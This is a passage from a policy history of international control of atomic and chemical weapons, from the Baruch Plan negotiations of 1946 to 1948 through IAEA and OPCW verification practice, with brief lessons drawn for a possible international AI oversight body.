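By doing research, a laboratory can at best make the same discoveries that others have made in secret, without learning that they have made them. The consultants' standard, that the Authority should be at least as well informed as any cheat, therefore assumes that the Authority would usually make each discovery before a cheat did or soon afterwards.

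The Authority's own research could plausibly have kept it at the frontier in explosives. The physics is the same everywhere, and the Authority would have had the money, the people and the legal right to work in the open. A secret team could have done calculations, but it could not have tested much without fissile material, which the Authority would have been tracking. Oppenheimer's version of the ban, which covered fissile material but not theoretical work, would also have left outside scientists free to point out what the Authority had missed. Their criticism would have mattered because the Authority would have had no competitors to correct it, and one or two laboratories can easily share a mistaken assumption.

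The case is weaker for enrichment, the consultants' own example, because a team can develop a new method with small amounts of ordinary uranium. The Manhattan Project tried gas centrifuges but dropped them in 1944. After the war, a small Soviet team that included captured German and Austrian scientists made them work. American laboratories had more experience of enrichment than anyone else, yet they learned much about the Soviet design from one of those scientists, Gernot Zippe, after the Soviet Union released him in 1956. An Authority with the same experts might also have dropped centrifuges and missed their potential. The episode does support the consultants' belief in contact between laboratories, since Zippe brought the knowledge with him.

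Contact with other scientists would have been hardest to arrange in the countries where it mattered most. Oppenheimer wrote in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1948) that a more modest plan might have been enough if the other side had not been a state in which secrecy and police control were normal. He saw that secrecy as a reason to ask for more internationalization. But it would also have limited what the Authority's scientists could hear from their colleagues there, since an unguarded remark could be dangerous. He had always thought that control was possible only through close collaboration between people of many nationalities, and he had hoped that joint work on atomic energy would help to change Soviet policy. On that view, the laboratories would have reduced secrecy as well as coping with it. If they had not reduced it, the Authority would have known little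 about what was going on in the Soviet Union, despite knowing a great deal about atomic energy.

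## How the research mandate fared at the United Nations, 1946 to 1948

Bernard Baruch changed several parts of the consultants' plan before he presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, but he kept the research mandate and stated it more strongly than they had. The twelve governments on the Commission then discussed international control for nearly two years, arguing mostly about who would own the mines and plants, the veto, and when the United States would give up its bombs. They argued less about research, and the mandate survived the negotiations better than the international ownership the consultants had tied it to.

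### Baruch asks for a world leader

In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed giving the Authority research duties "of an affirmative character" to keep it at the forefront, so that it could understand and therefore detect misuse of atomic energy. He added that it could be effective only as "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge". The consultants had asked only that the Authority be at least as well informed as any cheat, a standard that several organizations could meet at once, whereas only one could be the world's leader.

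Baruch also gave a reason that had little to do with detection. He said that leadership in knowledge carried great power, which would supplement the Authority's legal powers. He did not explain how, but presumably governments would want the Authority's reactor designs and methods, and so would hesitate to quarrel with it. However, a government that expected the Authority's other members to outvote it could take his statement as a threat.

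Later in the speech he said the Authority should have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. He repeated the consultants' argument that only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from safe work, and added that the research would help prevent illicit bomb-making. The consultants had relied mainly on the first reason, which is the stronger one.

He wanted the staff chosen for proven competence but also, as far as possible, from many countries. In 1946 these aims conflicted, because most of the people who knew how to enrich uranium or design a bomb were American, and some were British or Canadian. To lead the world from its first day, the Authority would have needed a mostly American staff, which would have made it look like an American laboratory under a UN flag. With an evenly mixed staff, it would have needed years to catch up.

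### What the Commission's reports gave the agency

In January 1946 the General Assembly asked the Commission for proposals on exchanging scientific information, controlling atomic energy, eliminating atomic weapons and protecting countries that kept their promises. The American plan added an international body that did research, which the Assembly had not asked for, and most of the Commission accepted the idea. The Commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

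In its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the Commission recommended that the "international control agency", its name for the Authority, have "positive research and developmental responsibilities" so that it would remain in the forefront of atomic knowledge. The report left out Baruch's demand that the agency be the world leader, and his explanation that an agency has to understand misuse before it can detect it. The Commission said only that the research would make the agency better at promoting the beneficial uses of atomic energy and eliminating the destructive ones. A delegate who read the clause without the American documents might not have known that it was connected to detecting violations.

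The monopoly survived in full, as the Commission wanted the agency to have "the exclusive right to carry on atomic research for destructive purposes". That wording may have been broader than Baruch's, since he had spoken of explosives, and a radioactive poison is destructive without exploding. The agency would also set safeguards for other people's nuclear physics research where it bore directly on the use of atomic energy, but it was not to interfere with pure science or its publication unless there was danger. It would therefore have supervised some of the laboratories it competed with for staff and discoveries.

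The same report said that governments should not regard the agency's ownership of mines and unmined ore as mandatory. The consultants had argued that the agency's staff would stay expert by running mines and other operations. The Commission kept the duty to stay expert but loosened one of the arrangements meant to make this possible.

According to Wu's study of the Baruch Plan, the Security Council left the disagreements unresolved and sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. A committee of the Commission then worked through the agency's functions in detail, and Oppenheimer testified on research during this stage, in April. On 27 August seven of the governments announced their support for the resulting proposals. *Seven States Agree on Plan*, a newspaper report preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, described an agency that would have "the final decision on what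 military research should be outlawed". If the reporter was right, the majority had partly answered who could redraw the line between safe and dangerous work when knowledge changed, a question the consultants had left open.

The Commission adopted its second report in September 1947. *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947), an item in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recorded that the Soviet Union rejected it and Poland abstained. The Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists the second report's proposals on research, which covered the agency's laboratories, freedom of research, help to countries that wanted to develop atomic energy, and an end to secrecy. They also prohibited research on atomic weapons by nations and persons. The index has an entry for restrictions on the agency's own research, so by 1947 the majority no longer wanted to leave that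 research unrestricted.

The ban applied to nations and persons, so it did not cover the international agency. The best evidence that the agency kept its right to do weapons research is a General Assembly vote on 4 November 1948. The Assembly approved the first report's recommendations, which included the agency's exclusive right, together with the second report's specific proposals, which included the ban. Under the approved plan, then, only the agency could study atomic weapons. The vote did not create the agency, because that needed a treaty, and the Soviet Union opposed the plan.

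### The Soviet proposals

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a draft convention that banned atomic weapons. He summarized it two years later, at the Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Governments would promise never to use such weapons and to prohibit anyone from making or storing them. They would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and within six months they would pass laws severely punishing violators. The draft set up no international body to check compliance, and therefore none with a research mandate. Gromyko did suggest that the Commission form a committee on scientific information, but its job would be to organize the exchange of information, not to do research.

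The promises in his summary covered using, making and storing the weapons, but not studying them. A government could have kept every promise and still paid a laboratory to design better bombs, as long as it built none. The American plan was much stricter on this point, because it would have closed every national weapons laboratory, including the American ones.

The Soviet government went much further on 11 June 1947, when it proposed an international control commission. Countries would keep their mines and plants. The commission would inspect them periodically, check the accounts of atomic materials, and carry out special investigations where it suspected a violation. It could make recommendations to governments and the Security Council but could not run or license anything.

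This control commission had research functions, which the index lists. The index entries for laboratories and for scientific help to other countries also point to the pages on the Soviet proposals. The commission would research peaceful uses of atomic energy, and countries would remain free to do the same kind of research. By mid-1947, therefore, both sides were proposing an international body with its own scientists and laboratories.

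The Soviet version combined inspectors and laboratories with government ownership of the plants, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had passed over when they tied research to international ownership. Its weakness was that the research had little to do with the inspections. Scientists who study reactors for peaceful purposes learn much of what a reactor inspector needs to know and somewhat less about enrichment, but they do not learn whether a new bomb design can use material that everyone had considered harmless. An inspector who came only periodically, and could only make recommendations, would also have had few chances to use what he learned from the laboratories.

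The majority rejected the Soviet proposals. In the spring of 1948 Canada, China, France and the United Kingdom argued in a joint statement that the Soviet plan ignored what was already known about the technical problem of control and could not protect anyone who kept the agreement. Their main complaint was about inspection.

### Objections to a monopoly of weapons research

Soviet delegates contested the monopoly, though it was never their main target. They proposed amendments to the first report early in 1947, and the Commission spent part of that summer on them. Several index entries for research with destructive purposes refer to pages on the remaining disagreements between the Soviet Union and the majority. Poland separately suggested changes to the proposals on research.

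Gromyko's general objection was to who would control the agency. He told the Security Council in March 1947 that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would run it. In June 1948 he called the Baruch Plan "a sort of international trust" for producing atomic energy, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. He was talking about production, but the worry applies equally to research. If the agency's majority, staff and starting knowledge had all been mainly Western, a Soviet government that closed its weapons laboratories would have depended on its rivals to tell it what atomic weapons could do.

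Oppenheimer's answer to this was to open the agency's work on explosives to every other laboratory. The agency would still have had a monopoly on the experiments, but everyone could have read the results. This fit poorly with Baruch's idea that the agency would draw power from knowing more than others. A Soviet reader in 1946 had only Baruch's speech to go on, because Oppenheimer's testimony came ten months later.

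Gromyko also argued that the Commission had to prohibit atomic weapons first, because control without a prohibition had no purpose, and he accused the United States of using the details of control to delay the prohibition. On this view, an agency that studied bombs was hard to justify, since it would continue the weapons work that the treaty was meant to end. The consultants' reply, that ignorance of such a weapon is dangerous, is unlikely to have persuaded anyone who did not already trust the agency.

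The majority replied that a treaty outlawing the weapons would fail on its own, because it would not protect the countries that kept it from those that broke it. Gromyko answered in 1948 that the same could be said of any international agreement, yet governments still sign them. He was right that the chance of a violation does not make a treaty worthless. But most treaties can survive some cheating, and the majority had reason to think this one could not, because a few hidden bombs might decide a war.

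The Commission had already answered the complaint about sovereignty by arguing that the effects of atomic energy were mainly international, so no country could treat it as a domestic matter. The majority also made some practical concessions. The second report limited the agency's inspections and required inspectors to get a warrant from a court or another designated body before searching certain private or restricted places. The restrictions on the agency's research probably came from the same wish to reassure governments that the agency would not become too powerful.

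The most damaging criticism from a Western scientist came from the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who won the Nobel Prize in 1948. In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, published that year, he defended the Soviet refusal as a reasonable response to a bad bargain. He argued that the Soviet Union was short of power and had more to gain from atomic energy than the United States, and that an Authority with a Western majority could have held back reactors on Soviet territory. In the early stages, outsiders would also have surveyed the country's territory and resources while the United States still had its bombs.

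His argument was mainly about power stations and military advantage, but it extends easily to research. A ban on national weapons research would have come after the Americans had done most of theirs and before Soviet scientists had finished. It would have ended the United States' right to continue and the Soviet Union's chance to catch up. The plan's only remedy was for the agency to share everything, and weapons secrets were to be shared last.

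### Did the research clause help to sink the plan?

The research mandate probably played very little part in the failure of the negotiations. Wu's study groups the disputes under three issues, the form of control, the stages of transition, and enforcement, and research is not one of them. In its third report, in May 1948, the UN Atomic Energy Commission attributed its failure to a cause outside its competence, meaning the state of relations between the great powers. Zaidi and Dafoe discuss secrecy, public opinion, and the broad but often shallow or cynical support for international control, but the research mandate is not among the main lessons they draw from the period.

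Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union behaved as if it expected to hand its atomic work over to an international agency soon. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December, five days before the Commission recommended that only an international agency should do atomic research for destructive purposes. In April and May 1948, while the Commission was finishing its third report, the United States tested new bomb designs at Enewetak Atoll that made better use of scarce fissile material.

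Baruch would probably have gained little by dropping the monopoly. The Soviet Union would still have objected to foreign managers in its industry and to the United States keeping its bomb until the later stages. The majority would not have accepted periodic inspection even if the research clause had followed Soviet wishes and limited laboratories to peaceful uses.

The negotiations are therefore weak evidence about whether a research mandate can work, because no agency ever had to carry one out. They are better evidence about what governments will accept on paper. Two hostile powers could both support an international body that researched the benefits of atomic energy, but they disagreed over research into the weapon. An international AI body would have trouble applying that distinction, because harmless and harmful uses of AI overlap so much that people who study one learn about the other.

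The General Assembly pressed the governments to keep talking, and they did until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had exploded its own atomic bomb, and any new agency would have had to replace two national weapons laboratories.

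## How the IAEA stays competent without weapons research

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, eight years after the talks on the Baruch Plan ended. President Eisenhower had proposed such a body to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. By then three countries had tested atomic bombs, and few people still expected governments to give up their mines and plants. The Agency therefore inspects sites that governments and companies own, an arrangement the Board of Consultants had judged hopeless in 1946. It has never had a weapons laboratory, so if the consultants were right, its inspectors would know too little to spot a violation.

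### What the Statute asks for

Under the IAEA Statute, its founding treaty, the Agency's objectives are to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The Statute also authorizes the Agency to assist research on atomic energy and to carry out any operation useful in that research, but only for peaceful purposes. This research mandate is narrower than the Authority's. The design is close to that of the control commission the Soviet Union proposed in 1947.

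Most IAEA inspections now rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA verifies that the government does not divert this material to weapons. By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the Director General's yearly safeguards report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

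The Agency has good practical reasons to police material and not bomb design. Every bomb needs fissile material, which inspectors can weigh and count. A design may exist only as calculations, and much of the experimental work behind it resembles work on ordinary explosives. The nuclear-weapon states also did not want to show their secrets to an international staff. Under the standard agreement, the Agency is to concentrate on the stages that involve material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made".

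That instruction still requires somebody to know what a bomb can be made from. The Agency's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium 235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). The figures came from outside experts, and the Agency has no means of testing them. In the 1990s critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, but the Agency kept its figure.

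The IAEA avoids some of these questions by treating almost all plutonium as equally dangerous, whether it comes from a power station or from a reactor built to supply bombs. Stricter rules of this kind would have let the 1946 Authority manage with less research.

### Laboratories, lent experts and borrowed plants

The Agency employs about 2,500 people. In the mid-2020s its regular budget was slightly over €400 million a year, of which about €160 million went to verification. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It has fewer than 300 inspectors, whereas the consultants had cited an estimate of 300 for a single enrichment plant. The two figures are not quite comparable, because most of today's sites hold little sensitive material, and seals, cameras and radiation detectors monitor them between visits.

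The Agency's laboratories are at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, on a site that opened in 1962. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*, eight of them cover subjects such as farming and health, and two are for safeguards. One safeguards laboratory analyses uranium and plutonium from declared plants so that the Agency can check the operators' accounts. The other analyses environmental samples, mostly pieces of cloth that inspectors have wiped over walls and equipment. Enrichment and the chemical extraction of plutonium shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and a single particle can show how far the uranium was enriched. According to an IAEA summary, the upgrade between 2012 and 2015 made the detection of uranium ten times more sensitive.

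Seibersdorf cannot do all this work. The conference paper *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* put its capacity at no more than a fifth of the about 600 environmental samples that inspectors were then collecting each year. National laboratories analyse the rest. In 2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories from 13 countries and the European Commission. The Agency codes the samples so that a laboratory does not know where they came from, and it regularly compares the laboratories' results.

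Some of these laboratories belong to weapons programmes. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page from the Savannah River National Laboratory, lists seven American members, six belonging to the Department of Energy and one to the armed forces. UKNNL (2026), the United Kingdom's national nuclear laboratory, lists two British members, its own site at Preston and AWE Aldermaston, where Britain designs and makes its warheads. The Agency does no weapons research, but it depends on measurement skills that weapons laboratories developed and still fund.

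New methods come largely from Member State Support Programmes, through which governments give the Agency equipment, money, specialists, and access to their plants. In the year to June 2025, 23 countries and the European Commission were working on 281 tasks. The American programme gave the Agency an instrument that measures the enrichment and mass of uranium in storage cylinders at centrifuge plants. The Swedish and Finnish programmes helped test a robot that checks spent fuel under water by the faint blue light it gives off. UKNNL puts the British contribution between 2021 and 2024 at over £5 million and more than 35 tasks.

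National specialists also help the Agency work out how a government might cheat. For each country, the Agency's analysts list the routes the government could use to get material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. The Agency calls a route near-term if it would take two years or less. Specialists from 13 countries and the European Commission helped to define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity and a list of the equipment and knowledge its builders would need. The consultants had expected the Authority to learn such things by running its own plants. The Agency instead asks people who run plants, some of whom work for governments it inspects.

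The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which replaced the earlier R&D Plan series, also names 17 abilities for which the Agency most needs outside help. They include ways to safeguard small reactors, enrichment plants and reactors on ships, and to determine the age of uranium or plutonium particles. None of the 17 concerns bomb design. The regular budget pays for inspections, but the IAEA admits that improvements depend heavily on voluntary money and help, and it is considering a fund that could accept donations from companies. Governments can therefore neglect a subject by giving nothing towards it.

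The IAEA also depends on member states' voluntary help to train its inspectors, because it has no reactor or enrichment plant of its own where they could practise. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which 11 people finished in the year to June 2025. The IAEA held 78 training courses for its staff that year, 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at member states' nuclear sites.

### Why experts leave after seven years

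Under its Statute, the Agency should keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Professional staff usually start on a three-year contract, and most may normally stay no more than seven years, though the Agency exempts some people whose skills it cannot easily replace. The limit brings in engineers with recent experience of working plants, and when they go home their governments gain people who understand safeguards. It also spreads the posts among many countries, which member governments care about.

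The Agency limits how long most staff can stay, so people leave when they have become most useful. An inspector spends half a year on the introductory course and probably another year or two learning to recognize what is normal at particular plants. A departing specialist in one country's programme takes away years of small observations that nobody wrote down. The Agency hires some former staff as consultants and has made retaining knowledge an official priority, so its managers evidently see the loss as a problem. The limit also means that the Agency cannot offer most people a career.

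Even so, the consultants' fear that only second-rate people would apply looks exaggerated. The Agency's scheme to recruit junior technical staff, started in 2024, has drawn applicants of more than 100 nationalities. This doesn't show how good the applicants are, but the Agency pays international salaries and offers work that many people consider worthwhile.

### Iraq, 1991: the method everyone had given up

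Iraq was a member of the NPT, and during the 1980s Agency inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared fuel where it should have been. Secret enrichment work was going on in other buildings at the site, but the inspectors had no routine right to enter them. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up everything connected with nuclear weapons. The Council told the Agency to find and remove this equipment with the help of a new UN Special Commission, and for the first time the inspectors could go almost anywhere.

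The first team arrived in May and visited a site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where it found very large halls with an enormous electricity supply. The Iraqis had already removed the machinery, and the inspectors could not say with confidence what the halls had been for. They had walked through a forbidden factory without recognizing it, a situation the consultants had described in 1946.

Tarmiya was an electromagnetic separation plant. Its machines, called calutrons, turn a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles and send it through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium 235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium 238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Oak Ridge used more than a thousand calutrons during the war to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States soon switched to gaseous diffusion, which cost less, and later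 declassified much of what it knew about calutrons. By the 1980s hardly anyone in the West considered them a likely route to a bomb, and the officials who set export controls paid little attention to their parts.

The identification came mostly from outside the Agency. American laboratories had reportedly found revealing uranium particles on the clothes of Western hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha in 1990. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the Gulf War described the programme. By most accounts, John Googin, a chemist who had worked at the Oak Ridge calutron plant since the Second World War, recognized the parts in photographs from Iraq. In late June a second team, under David Kay, caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying calutron magnets out of a military site near Fallujah. The inspectors photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, and on 7 July Iraq admitted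 to the programme.

The episode supports the consultants only in part. The inspectors did fail to recognize an enrichment method, but it was 50 years old and there were books about it. Research at the technical frontier in the 1980s would have dealt with centrifuges and lasers, and an agency that did such research might have forgotten calutrons sooner than others. The help came instead from a man who remembered them after nearly half a century at one plant, and the Agency's own staff rules make such long service almost impossible. However expert they were, the inspectors could not have entered the buildings next door before 1991.

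Governments responded by giving the Agency more information and access. Inspectors began routinely taking environmental samples. In 1997 the Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state declares much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to more places. It was in force in 144 states by June 2025.

In 2002 the inspectors returned to Iraq. American officials claimed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to make centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Agency's experts examined the tubes and concluded that Iraq had most likely wanted them for artillery rockets. In March 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Searches after the American invasion confirmed this. The American government had weapons laboratories to advise it, and some of their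 scientists also doubted the claim. The Agency got the answer right with months of access and a few people who knew centrifuges well.

### South Africa, 1993: checking a dismantled arsenal

South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs, then dismantled them, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the design documents before joining the NPT in July 1991. The government declared its uranium to the IAEA but did not mention the bombs. Inspectors therefore had to judge whether it had declared all the uranium from an enrichment plant that had run for more than ten years, without knowing what the uranium had been for.

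In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. The Agency then added nuclear weapons specialists to its team. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and compared the result with the amounts the weapons programme had received and returned. They examined the remaining parts of the bombs and the buildings where engineers had assembled them. They also watched workers disable two shafts in the Kalahari desert that had been dug for a nuclear test. In September the Agency reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the declared stock was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme survived.

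Most of this work was accounting. The weapons specialists could judge whether the documents, the leftover parts and the number of bombs were consistent, which an ordinary inspector could not. South Africa also cooperated by letting the team go where it asked and talk to the people who had built the bombs. The work would have been much harder if the government had wanted to hide one bomb, because small measurement errors over ten years of enrichment can add up to a worrying amount of uranium.

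### Why the Agency borrows its weapons experts

Under the NPT, nuclear-weapon states may not help any other country to make nuclear weapons, and the other members may not seek such help. National secrecy laws also make it a crime to pass on weapons information without permission. The treaty binds governments, and nothing in the Statute forbids the Agency's staff from knowing how a bomb works. But the staff come from all over the world. If the Agency taught its inspectors weapons physics, many of them would have to leave under the seven-year rule and would take that knowledge home to countries that have promised not to seek help making nuclear weapons.

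The Agency therefore keeps this knowledge to a few people who already had it, mostly citizens of nuclear-weapon states who have worked in their own countries' laboratories. It hires some of them and borrows others for particular jobs. For example, Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003 and was found to have bought drawings of a bomb from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Agency staff with weapons backgrounds examined the drawings in Tripoli, sealed them and let them go to the United States for safekeeping. Their colleagues learned only what they needed to know.

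The Agency also has to protect what it learns during ordinary inspections, including commercial secrets. Since 1997 its confidentiality rules have given staff access to information only if their work requires it. This protects the states it inspects, but an analyst who studies one part of a country's programme may not see details that would have explained another.

Borrowing specialists also creates a political problem, because they come from a handful of countries, often the ones making the accusation. Iraq complained that the UN Special Commission was spying for the United States, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work for its own purposes. An agency that trained its own weapons scientists from many countries would be easier to trust on this point, but it would also spread knowledge of bomb design.

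### Iran: bomb work that leaves no uranium

In 2005 the United States gave the Agency documents that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead, and other governments later added more. Iran called them forgeries. The Agency's staff compared them with purchasing records, interviews and their own findings, and in December 2015 published their conclusion that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and a few afterwards. They found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant technical skills, and they saw no credible signs of it after 2009. The staff had to understand detonators, neutron sources and the compression of metal by explosives to reach this judgement, but they could not have begun without other countries' intelligence.

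The Agency's authority to make this judgement was in dispute. The standard safeguards agreement is for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material does not go to weapons. Iran and some lawyers concluded that experiments with detonators are outside the Agency's authority unless they involve uranium or plutonium. ElBaradei partly agreed, and told the board in 2006 that the Agency had only limited legal authority to investigate weapons work unconnected to nuclear material. Those who favour a wider reading answer that the Agency must also make sure that a country has no undeclared material, and that work on a bomb is one of the best clues to where such material might be.

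The Additional Protocol obliges governments to declare research on enrichment, reactors and other parts of the fuel cycle, but its definition of such research leaves out weapon design. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers went further by banning Iran from certain activities useful for designing a bomb, such as computer simulations of nuclear explosives. Russia then denied that the Agency had any mandate to check this part of the deal. The dispute matters because an engineer can test much of a bomb with a substitute such as tungsten, which leaves no uranium to find.

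The Agency has had most success where bomb work left uranium behind. In 2019 and 2020 its inspectors took samples at three places in Iran that the government had never declared, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Director General Rafael Grossi reminded the IAEA board in June 2025 that laboratories had found man-made uranium particles in samples from all three. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the Agency. Grossi reported in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The charge concerned unexplained uranium, so the board did not have to rule on the Agency's authority over weapon design.

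Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in soon after. Iran has not let the Agency into the bombed sites since. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Agency estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".

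The IAEA aims to detect within a month if a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium goes missing, as it reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for about 17 months. Its only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The Agency wrote in its 13 November report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It also does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Iran declared the plant, near Isfahan, the day before the bombing began, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day.

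The Agency's problem here is access, which more research would not provide. Its staff already know how to recognize enriched uranium, how much Iran had and which tunnels they want to inspect.

### What the record says about the 1946 claim

The consultants claimed that a control body needs people who understand weapons, and the Agency's experience supports this. The specialists who checked South Africa's bombs, read Libya's drawings and assessed the Iranian documents all needed a weapons background. The consultants also claimed that the body must do weapons research itself to have such people, but the Agency's record mostly contradicts this. The Agency borrowed its specialists and, as far as anyone knows, they were good enough.

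The Agency's best technical work has been in detection research, which the consultants hardly discussed. It had an early success in North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once. Agency inspectors took samples, and laboratories, some of them American, measured how long ago the plutonium had been separated. The results showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. This work required no knowledge of bomb design. With good enough instruments, analysts can sometimes detect cheating without knowing much about how it was done.

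But the Agency has seldom been the first to find a secret plant. Iraq's calutrons came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israeli intelligence found the reactor Syria was building, which Israel bombed in 2007. The consultants would probably have expected this of an inspectorate. Bomb research probably would not have helped in any of these cases, because the difficulty was knowing where to look. The Authority they proposed, with its own geologists and engineers working in every country, would have helped more if governments had allowed it.

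The argument that a control body needs its own research to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work has held up better. The Agency cannot check for itself whether 8 kilograms is the right amount of plutonium to worry about. It has to trust the nuclear-weapon states, which have their own reasons for saying little. This has done limited harm, because the rules are coarse and the physics of a simple fission bomb has changed little since the 1950s. An expert who left a weapons laboratory ten years ago can still tell whether a bomb built from a set of drawings would work.

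Borrowing weapons experts also works for the Agency because most of them come from countries it is not trying to catch. The nuclear-weapon states do not want more countries to have the bomb, so they gain by helping the inspectors, and the treaty does not subject their own weapons programmes to inspection. An international AI body that borrowed experts from AI companies would be taking them from the organizations it was supposed to oversee, and their knowledge would be out of date much sooner.

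## How the chemical weapons inspectorate relies on national laboratories

The IAEA analyses some of its own samples and borrows weapons experts when it needs them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on governments even more, because national laboratories analyse the samples that its inspectors cannot resolve on site. The OPCW opened in The Hague in 1997 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making, storing and using chemical weapons. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*, 193 countries have ratified the treaty. The OPCW has never had a laboratory that develops new poisons, even to learn what they might look like.

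### What the inspectors look for

The OPCW's permanent staff of about 500 form its Technical Secretariat. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), their main tasks are to check governments' declarations, inspect declared military and industrial sites, and investigate alleged attacks. They would also carry out a challenge inspection if one member accused another, but no member asked for one in the Convention's first 25 years.

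The Convention bans every toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on one of the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely look for. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses. Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities. A new poison is therefore banned as a weapon from the start, but inspectors have little reason to look for it until governments add it to a schedule.

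Each member may keep up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection, so a defence laboratory can make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, antidotes and detectors. The 1946 plan would have forbidden nations from doing equivalent work on atomic explosives.

### What happens to a sample

An inspector who takes a soil or wipe sample seals it and records everyone who handles it afterwards. The inspected country may keep a portion. Portable instruments can identify many chemicals on site. If the inspectors need more certainty, they send the sample to the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague, where staff check the seals and divide the sample. The staff add control samples, some with no relevant chemicals and some with a chemical they have added. The Director-General then chooses at least two designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the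 OPCW has certified, to analyse the set.

The national laboratories mostly use mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and weighs them. An analyst identifies a chemical by comparing its fragment pattern with a reference pattern, and the OPCW keeps a shared database of these. The laboratories report separately, and the Secretariat compares their results. If a laboratory misses a chemical planted in a control sample or finds poison in a clean one, the Secretariat has reason to distrust the rest of that laboratory's report.

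The laboratories work under strict confidentiality agreements. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the OPCW does not publicly disclose which laboratories worked on a particular case.

### Earning and losing designation

To become designated, a laboratory needs international accreditation for its quality controls and must pass the OPCW's proficiency tests, held about twice a year. It receives samples without being told what is in them and has 15 days to report. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), who runs Türkiye's designated laboratory, explains in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* that one or two of the chemicals are often missing from the databases. Matching patterns is therefore not always enough, and the laboratory may have to make the chemical itself to prove what it found. She also notes that a laboratory fails if it reports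 a chemical that is not there.

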